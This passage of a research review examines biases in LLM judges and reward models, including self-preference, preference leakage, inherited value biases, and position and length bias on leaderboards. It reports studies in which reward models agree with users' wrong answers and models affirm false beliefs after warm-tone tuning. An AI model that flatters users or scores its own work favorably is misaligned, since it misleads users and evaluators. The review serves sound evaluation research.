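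These results suggest a fourth explanation. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program. It would then pass the incorrect program even if it didn't recognize the code as its own or find the style familiar.

Pombal and colleagues also tested recognition and perplexity directly in nine open-weight judges. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its own output as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This supports the recognition explanation, although a judge might also claim a program as its own because it looks correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the ratio fell from 1.03 for the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity to 0.17 for the quarter with the highest, as the familiarity explanation predicts. The perplexity results on the other two benchmarks were too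 imprecise to be conclusive.

Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and a study that counts these picks as favoritism will overstate the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers with a control group of matched outputs. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects remained statistically significant.

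### Separating favoritism from leniency

Most work judged by LLMs has no program to check it, and human ratings are then the natural reference. Comparing a judge's scores with them isn't enough, because a judge that scores everything generously will overrate its own answers too. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, it is:

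**judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)**

β measures how closely the judge follows human ratings, γ is self-preference, the extra score it gives its own answers, and λ is family preference, the extra score it gives other models in its developer's line. If people rate two answers at 0.5, a judge with β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and no leniency gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's.

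Nine LLMs from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators rated every answer on the same scales. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

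The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also about 0.02.

An effect of this size could partly come from noise in the human ratings. Suppose a perfectly fair judge writes answers that are 0.04 better than average, and noise halves the estimated β from 1 to 0.5. Only 0.02 of the advantage would then be attributed to quality, and the other 0.02 would appear as self-preference. The same error would make weak models appear to underrate their own answers, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest models. The human ratings were noisy by one measure, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with ratings from an uninvolved family of LLMs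 as the reference, which makes it less likely that noise explains the whole effect.

The regression can't show why a judge favors itself. If a judge prefers a certain style more than people do, and writes in that style, γ includes the difference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but the researchers did not similarly control for wording or formatting. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other LLMs as the reference, found that response style and the data used in later training influence self-preference.

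### Stronger judges are not reliably fairer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models show less self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and its choice of its own answer counted only if it made that choice in both orders. The baseline was the rate at which a model chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

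The table shows seven of the models. The last column gives their accuracy on pairs of other models' answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Chose its own | Baseline | Self-preference | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
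| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored the others, and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its accuracy as a judge predicted its self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge and also the most biased towards itself.

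Subtracting the baseline corrects for verdicts that flip with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general preferences for length and style, but this seems too strong. Either answer in a baseline pair could equally be the designated one, so the baseline should be about half the judge's consistency rate, whatever length or style the judge prefers. If a judge prefers lists and writes more of them than other models do, that preference still counts as self-preference after the subtraction.

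The choice of reference can reverse the result for a single model. In *Play Favorites*, GPT-4o overrated itself by the human standard. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges' ratings of their own answers with the average of the other judges' ratings on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions. There, GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%, while GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90%. The two studies also used different questions and rival models, so neither result is a fixed property of GPT-4o.

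### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author labels on the news summaries in their study without changing the text, which kept quality and wording the same. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring the other summary when it was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a larger test on ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Using ready-made sentences removed differences in wording, but the models still had recognizable habits of choice. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the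 time, compared with 10% by chance.

When the selections were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to zero without two judges whose scores barely varied. A version of the analysis that allowed self-preference to vary by judge found large differences, so an average of zero doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

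Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But the task removes familiar wording, so it is a weak test of whether perplexity matters in ordinary answers.

The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labeled each as either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference. Six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" work.

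In a follow-up on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Neither familiarity nor quality can explain these shifts. Judges therefore respond to authorship when the prompt states it, as it may when a model reviews its own draft. Most evaluations hide the author, so the judge would have to recognize its own text before authorship could affect its scores.

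### Is a preference for English a preference for the familiar?

Language bias, a tendency to favor answers in one language over another, offers another test of the perplexity explanation. LLMs learn from far more English than Yoruba, so English answers might win because they are more predictable. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges questions from a professionally translated version of MMLU, each with a right answer in one language and a wrong answer in another, and told them to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which indicates a preference for English answers. When the question was in another language, some judges still favored English and others favored the language of the question.

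The researchers then calculated each answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the judge model. In M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained for judging, the correlation between the difference in log perplexity and the strength of the preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. Adding the answer's language to the regression improved the fit, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

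Perplexity may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues measured it by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, which adds error. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because a model may split a Yoruba word into more pieces than an English one. Still, a judge that is weak in Yoruba may prefer the English answer for that reason, regardless of how familiar the phrasing is.

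### Models trained on a judge's writing

A model can also resemble a judge because it learned from the judge's answers. Developers often have a strong LLM write example answers and then train a smaller "student" model on them. If the same LLM or a relative later acts as judge, it may favor the student for features that the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name and described three ways in which the judge and the LLM that wrote the training data can be related:

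- **Same model:** one LLM both writes the data and judges the student.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two descends from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes of a model line, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three LLMs then judged these student models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of open-ended questions.

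The preference leakage score measures how much a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average under the two judges in the comparison, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so its score is 20%. The final score is the average of the two students' scores.

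The table shows results for Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini. In the inheritance case, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student model.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
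| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In an evenly matched pair, a score of 23.6% means one judge gives a student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gives the same student 38%. The effect was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, but much weaker between models in the same family. Mixing in data from people or other models reduced the effect in proportion to the share mixed in, with no safe threshold.

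Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, at −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The score compares two judges with each other rather than with people, so it can't detect a preference that both share. It also doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth when they disagree.

Recognition is an unlikely explanation, since the judges were no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. Yet a small classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their source. To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another LLM rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm were removed, to 9.8% when formatting was removed, and to 11.2% when word choice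 was changed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, the largest reduction was smaller, from 18.8% to 14.5%. Style therefore accounts for a substantial part of the effect, although the rewriting may also have introduced patterns from the other LLM.

Leakage also depends on how the student learns from the judge. Training on the judge's answers produced the 23.6% leakage in the table, while training on the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers produced 5.2%. Showing an untrained student four of the judge's answers in the prompt produced no leakage.

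## Are style preferences inherited from the underlying model or learned later?

A student model can pick up a judge's style by training on the judge's answers. The judge may have got its preferences from the model it was built on, but "inherited" means different things for a prompted judge and a trained one.

A prompted judge has the same weights as its underlying model, so it has the same biases. The prompt still affects which biases appear. GPT-4o, for example, favored padded answers only when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. For a prompted judge, the remaining question is which stage of the model's training produced the bias.

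A judge that is trained further starts as a copy of the underlying model. For a reward model, developers usually add a new output layer to produce the score. Training may then preserve, remove or replace an existing preference. Researchers can test this by training two different underlying models on the same data. Suppose their style weights in the choice model, s, start at 1.2 and 0.2. If the weights are unchanged after training, the judges inherited the preference, whereas if both end at 0.7, the training data determined it. A weight of 0.7 in a single trained judge could have either explanation.

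### "Freedom" and "Love"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of inheritance in reward models. It began with a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

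To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value, agency (individual goals, such as success, ability and freedom) and communion (relationships, such as love, family and friendship). Each reward model scored the words as answers to 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

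On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, which suggests that the words' meaning mattered and not only their familiarity. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. If the rankings are normally distributed, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. On average, the top ten words for the Gemma reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for the Llama ones included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

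A second set of lists, covering moral concepts, gave a less clear result. The family that ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing also ranked them higher, rather than lower, as the worst thing. This looks more like a preference for certain words than a value, which would make it closer to a style preference.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the underlying models. They calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion.

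### Training two reward models on the same data

The ten reward models differed in their training as well as their underlying models, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and data for both. They trained one pair of reward models on Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from a separate collection.

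In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps apart, and then held steady for the rest of the 9,578 steps. Across the runs, the size of the gap depended little on the source of the data, but it was smaller with more data. About 100,000 pairs were enough to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

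Qwen 2.5 3B was harder to change. As a reward model, it favored communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on 106,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that developer used a method designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

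These runs are good evidence that a reward model can inherit a preference from its underlying model. The runs alone don't show that the preference began in pretraining, because the reward models started from instruction-tuned weights. The evidence for a pretraining origin comes from the word probabilities in the pretrained models.

### A difference in formatting that did not last

The preferences in these experiments concern values expressed in single words. None of the runs measured whether a reward model favors long answers or lists.

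One of the analyses did turn up a formatting difference. Reinforcement learning on a reward model raises the probability of answers that score well, and the change in an answer's log probability is proportional to its reward, apart from a constant. The researchers therefore treated the difference between any two language models as if a hidden reward had turned one into the other. For a token to which Gemma gives probability p and Llama gives q, their score is:

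**½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)**

A positive score means that Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does. The first factor prevents the ranking from being dominated by tokens that neither model is likely to write. If Llama gives a token a probability of 40% and Gemma gives it 5%, the score is 0.47.

The table compares Llama 3.2 3B with three sizes of Gemma 2, all instruction-tuned, on the question about the greatest thing ever.

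| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Markdown marker for bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | +0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| 9B | +0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| 27B | +1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

With the smallest Gemma, the bold marker had the largest absolute score of any token, just ahead of "Freedom". The marker's score almost disappeared with the larger models, while the difference in values grew. Freedom also scored above Love in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested. The formatting habit therefore seems specific to one model, not shared by the whole Gemma family. It is also a habit in writing, and a model that often writes in bold may not become a reward model that scores bold text higher.

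Christian and colleagues state in their conclusion that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, in contrast to values. They don't test this, but they cite their earlier finding that reward models are less sensitive than ordinary LLMs to grammar and stylistic variation in an answer. That finding gives the claim some support, at least for very short answers.

### Different models, the same learned preference

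Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of preference and reached nearly the opposite result. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* describes how they put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before otherwise identical answers. An unbiased reward model would favor each version half the time.

Researchers trained reward models from seven underlying models on Reddit discussions, using upvotes to show which of two comments readers preferred. One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal-advice threads, chose an answer beginning "I am a woman." over the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time. It also chose the answer beginning "I am a woman." over the same answer beginning "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage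 points.

Before any preference training, the researchers asked the underlying models which answer was better, and each model had its own pattern of preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly favored "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models converged on favoring "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial prefixes, though the racial pattern was less consistent.

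The direction of the preference also depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, which consists of model-written answers, favored answers without a gender statement, the opposite of what they learned from Reddit. Since the underlying models were the same, the data must account for much of the effect. Kumar and colleagues did not identify which training examples produced it.

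The convergence may be less complete than it looks. When two answers differ only in a prefix, a reward model picks the one it scores higher, however small the gap. Reward models with weights of 0.1 and 1.0 would therefore both choose the "woman" version almost every time. The method shows that the direction of the preference converged, but it could miss a difference in strength that came from the underlying models.

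### How both results can hold

The way reward models learn suggests an explanation. For each training pair, the model calculates the probability p that the preferred answer beats the rejected one, and training adjusts the weights to raise p. In the choice model, the push on the style weight s from one pair is proportional to:

**(1 − p) × (x of the preferred answer − x of the rejected answer)**

If both answers contain a list, or neither does, the difference is zero and the pair has no effect on s. If only one contains a list, the pair moves s up if that answer won and down if it lost. Suppose lists win two-thirds of such pairs and the answers are otherwise equally good. With enough pairs, s settles at ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it started at 0.2 or 1.2.

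Preference data should therefore overwrite a preference when many pairs differ in the relevant feature, and leave it mostly unchanged when few do. Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ in whether they favor freedom or love. Reddit comments often mention the writer's background, and those mentions may be related to upvotes. Neither study counted how many pairs differ in these features, so this is a conjecture. A real network also has no separate weight for each feature, so training on one feature can change others.

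Kumar and colleagues saw convergence with Reddit datasets of around 10,000 pairs each, while Christian and colleagues needed about ten times as many to largely close their gap, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between the results. The training method may have contributed. Christian and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, which could preserve more of the underlying model.

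### Crossing models with instruction data

For a prompted judge, the question is whether its biases come from pretraining or from later stages. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds because randomness in training can also change a model's biases.

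They then measured 32 cognitive biases known from human psychology, such as the framing effect, in which a choice depends on how the prompt describes the options. Each score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the reverse of the usual human tendency. The table shows the scores for three of the biases, averaged over the seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
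|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The first two depend on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the instruction data. The illusion of control, which is overestimating one's influence over events, depends on both, although its scores varied a lot between random seeds.

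The researchers compared all 32 biases at once by grouping the models by pretrained model and, separately, by instruction data, then measuring how distinct the groups were. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is still a weak separation, so pretraining leaves much of a model's bias pattern unexplained. The researchers found the same ordering in models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

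Some of these biases barely existed before instruction tuning. In the original versions of the models, tuning moved the score for belief bias on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency, which instruction tuning brings out. If they are right, a pretrained model could show no bias when tested even though pretraining had already determined which way the bias would later go.

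The study is limited as evidence about judges because it did not include preference training or ask the models to compare answers, and none of the 32 biases it tested concerns length or formatting. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the models before tuning.

### Following one model through its training

Researchers can see when a preference appears in OLMo 3, an open model, because its developer has released checkpoints from each stage of training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the 7B version for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, on 4,442 topics. They called a choice biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. They called the bias "deep" if the model also tended to give that answer in everyday scenarios,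 such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and "shallow" if it did not.

In the pretrained model, 9.8% of the topics had a deep bias and 8.0% a shallow one. By the end of training, deep biases had risen to 12.6% and shallow ones to 38.9%. The final model's favorite answer matched the pretrained model's for 62.3% of the deepest biases but only 20.7% of the shallowest. Some of the growth in shallow bias may come from later training making the model more certain, which would push more answers over the 65% threshold. But the low match rate among shallow biases suggests that many of those favorite answers were new.

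This may also help reconcile the reward-model studies. The agency and communion difference held across 54 wordings of the question and was present in the pretrained models, much like a deep bias. The identity statements always used the same few words, so the preference among them may have been shallower. However, Vo and colleagues did not test reward models, and choosing a favorite butterfly is quite different from preferring bullet points.

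Some preferences first appear during preference training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, also went through DPO but did not develop the preference. Its pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat answers. The likely cause is therefore the content of the preference data rather than DPO itself, although the two training pipelines may differ in other ways.

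Supervised fine-tuning can have similar effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training five models on conversations with a warmer tone, with no preference data, made them affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness in preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of style preferences in the training data. Their four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, were all trained on the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

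The trained models' preferences were stronger than this. On the edited pairs described earlier, the features' average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

Part of this amplification arises because the comparison records only which response scores higher. By the earlier calculation, a reward model that learned the 65.5% preference for lists exactly would give lists a weight of about 0.64. It would then score the list version higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. A modest preference in the data can become nearly universal in the verdicts, even if the reward model has learned its strength correctly. This can't explain why the models favored features that people disliked, but those preferences could come from the training data if its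 annotators had different tastes from the people in the test.

Vagueness is harder to explain this way. Its correlation with the preferred answer in the training data was about the same as its correlation with people's choices in the test, yet the reward models favored vague answers much more than people did. The preference could come from the underlying models, or from some other feature that often accompanies vagueness in preferred answers. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it reports averages over the four reward models and doesn't test the underlying models before preference training.

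Later training can change a reward model's style preferences. In one study, researchers fine-tuned reward models on new pairs that ranked a good answer above a rejected answer that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate one feature. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This doesn't establish where the preferences came from, because training can remove a preference whatever its source.

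Length bias also seems to depend heavily on later training. In *One Bias After Another*, an older reward model based on DeBERTa favored long answers to math problems, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. The researchers attribute this reversal to preference data that developers curated to remove length bias. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why Skywork-Critic lacked the length bias of their other three judges.

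### Same training or same underlying model?

Four reward models in *One Bias After Another* allow a rough comparison between the influence of the underlying model and that of later training. Three share a training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but have different underlying models. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, shares an underlying model with one of the three but was trained differently. The table shows how often each agreed with a user's wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right.

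| Reward model | Underlying model | Agreed with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

Replacing Llama with Qwen made a difference of 7 points between the two Skywork models of the same size, while changing the Llama model's training made a difference of 27. Training appears to matter more than the underlying model for this form of flattery, but the result may not generalize because it rests on only one comparison of each kind.

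The same paper comes closest to showing that reward models inherit a preference for a particular writing style. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more familiar an answer was to that model than to the others, then correlated this with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The average doesn't show whether a reward model favors the style of its own underlying model. The paper also cites an earlier finding that reward models rank answers from their own underlying model's family slightly higher. Inheritance could explain this, but so equally could preference data that contained many answers from that family.

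Evidence from trained judges suggests that position bias is at least partly inherited. Pretrained models already have the bias, partly because of the architecture they share with judges. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) fine-tuned Vicuna models as judges on GPT-4's verdicts. With 3,500 training examples, swapping the answers changed the 7B judge's verdict in favor of the first position on 19.8% of pairs and in favor of the second on 6.7%. With 100,000 examples, the figures were 12.3% and 5.1%, and for a 33B judge they were 6.9% and 5.2%.

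GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second position, at 6.1% and 8.1%, so the judges can't have learned their position bias simply by copying its verdicts. That bias could have come from Vicuna and faded as training continued. There is no direct measurement of Vicuna's bias because, before it was trained to judge, the 13B version failed to give usable scores on 77% of the questions.

Among trained judges and reward models, there is direct evidence of inheritance only for the preference for agency or communion words. Pretrained models already differ in this preference, and the difference remains after identical preference training. The identity-statement results are direct evidence that training can replace a preference. Length and formatting preferences are better explained by preference data, but none of these studies measured the same style preference in several underlying models before and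 after training them on the same pairs.

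## How do these biases change win rates, rankings and training?

A style preference affects a comparison in the same way whether the judge inherited it or learned it later. Suppose one chatbot's answers are worse than another's by 0.3 in log-odds. Under the choice model, it wins 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or 43%, of comparisons. If the judge also adds 0.8 for its style, the log-odds become −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 and the worse chatbot wins 62%, which reverses the ranking.

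A larger test doesn't fix this. With 100 questions, the measured win rate would usually fall between 53% and 72%, and with 10,000 it would usually fall between 61% and 63%. The range narrows around 62%, which leaves the correct figure of 43% further outside it.

How much style bias distorts the win rate depends on how much the two chatbots actually differ in quality. The table shows the weaker chatbot's win rate with and without the same style advantage of 0.8.

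| Quality gap (log-odds) | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 23% |

A style advantage reverses a ranking only if it is larger than the quality gap, so rankings between chatbots of similar quality are the most likely to flip. In the last row, the bias nearly doubles the weaker chatbot's win rate but leaves it well behind.

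When the judge sees every pair in both orders, position bias helps each chatbot equally often, so it can shrink the gap between them but not reverse it. With the bias estimated earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, the worse chatbot in the example would win 49.7% of comparisons instead of 43%, and most tests would be too small to detect the difference.

### When the order is fixed

Early evaluations often presented the two answers to the judge in only one order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how much this could matter. They had a judge score Vicuna-13B's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, and instructed it not to let the order affect its scores.

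| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when its answers came second and on 2 when they came first. GPT-4 favored the first answer, but less strongly. When Vicuna was compared with Alpaca, a weaker model, its win rate under GPT-4 was the same in either order. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's verdicts were relatively stable when its scores for the two answers differed by 3 or more, and often changed when they differed by 1 or less.

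These results are mainly of historical interest, because the major benchmarks now randomize the order or use both. A fixed order can also be fairly harmless on a leaderboard where every model faces the same opponent. If the opponent always comes first, position bias shifts every model's log-odds of winning by the same amount, which changes the win rates but not the rankings. This may be why *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that judging each pair once instead of twice made very little difference on Arena-Hard. Changing the order doesn't correct for style bias, because an answer is just as long in either position.

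### AlpacaEval and the request for more detail

AlpacaEval is the best-documented case of answer length changing a leaderboard. Each model answers 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's developers randomized the order of answers from the start but didn't correct for length, because people in their data had shown a similar preference for long answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit that preference with answers so long that human raters probably wouldn't have rewarded them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked a model to be as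 concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent, before and after the correction described below.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
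| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on how much detail the prompt requested. Claude 2.1 normally ranked just below GPT-4 and Mixtral, but when asked for detail, it ranked above the standard versions of both.

### Predicting the result at equal length

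The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

**log-odds of beating the opponent = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + question term**

The model term is the model's general advantage over the opponent, and the question term accounts for some questions being harder for the opponent than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first.

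The corrected win rate is calculated by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the questions. Suppose the model term is −0.3, the question term is zero, φ is 1.05, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 1.05 × tanh(1), or about 0.8, which gives a raw win rate of 62% and a corrected one of 43%, as in the opening example.

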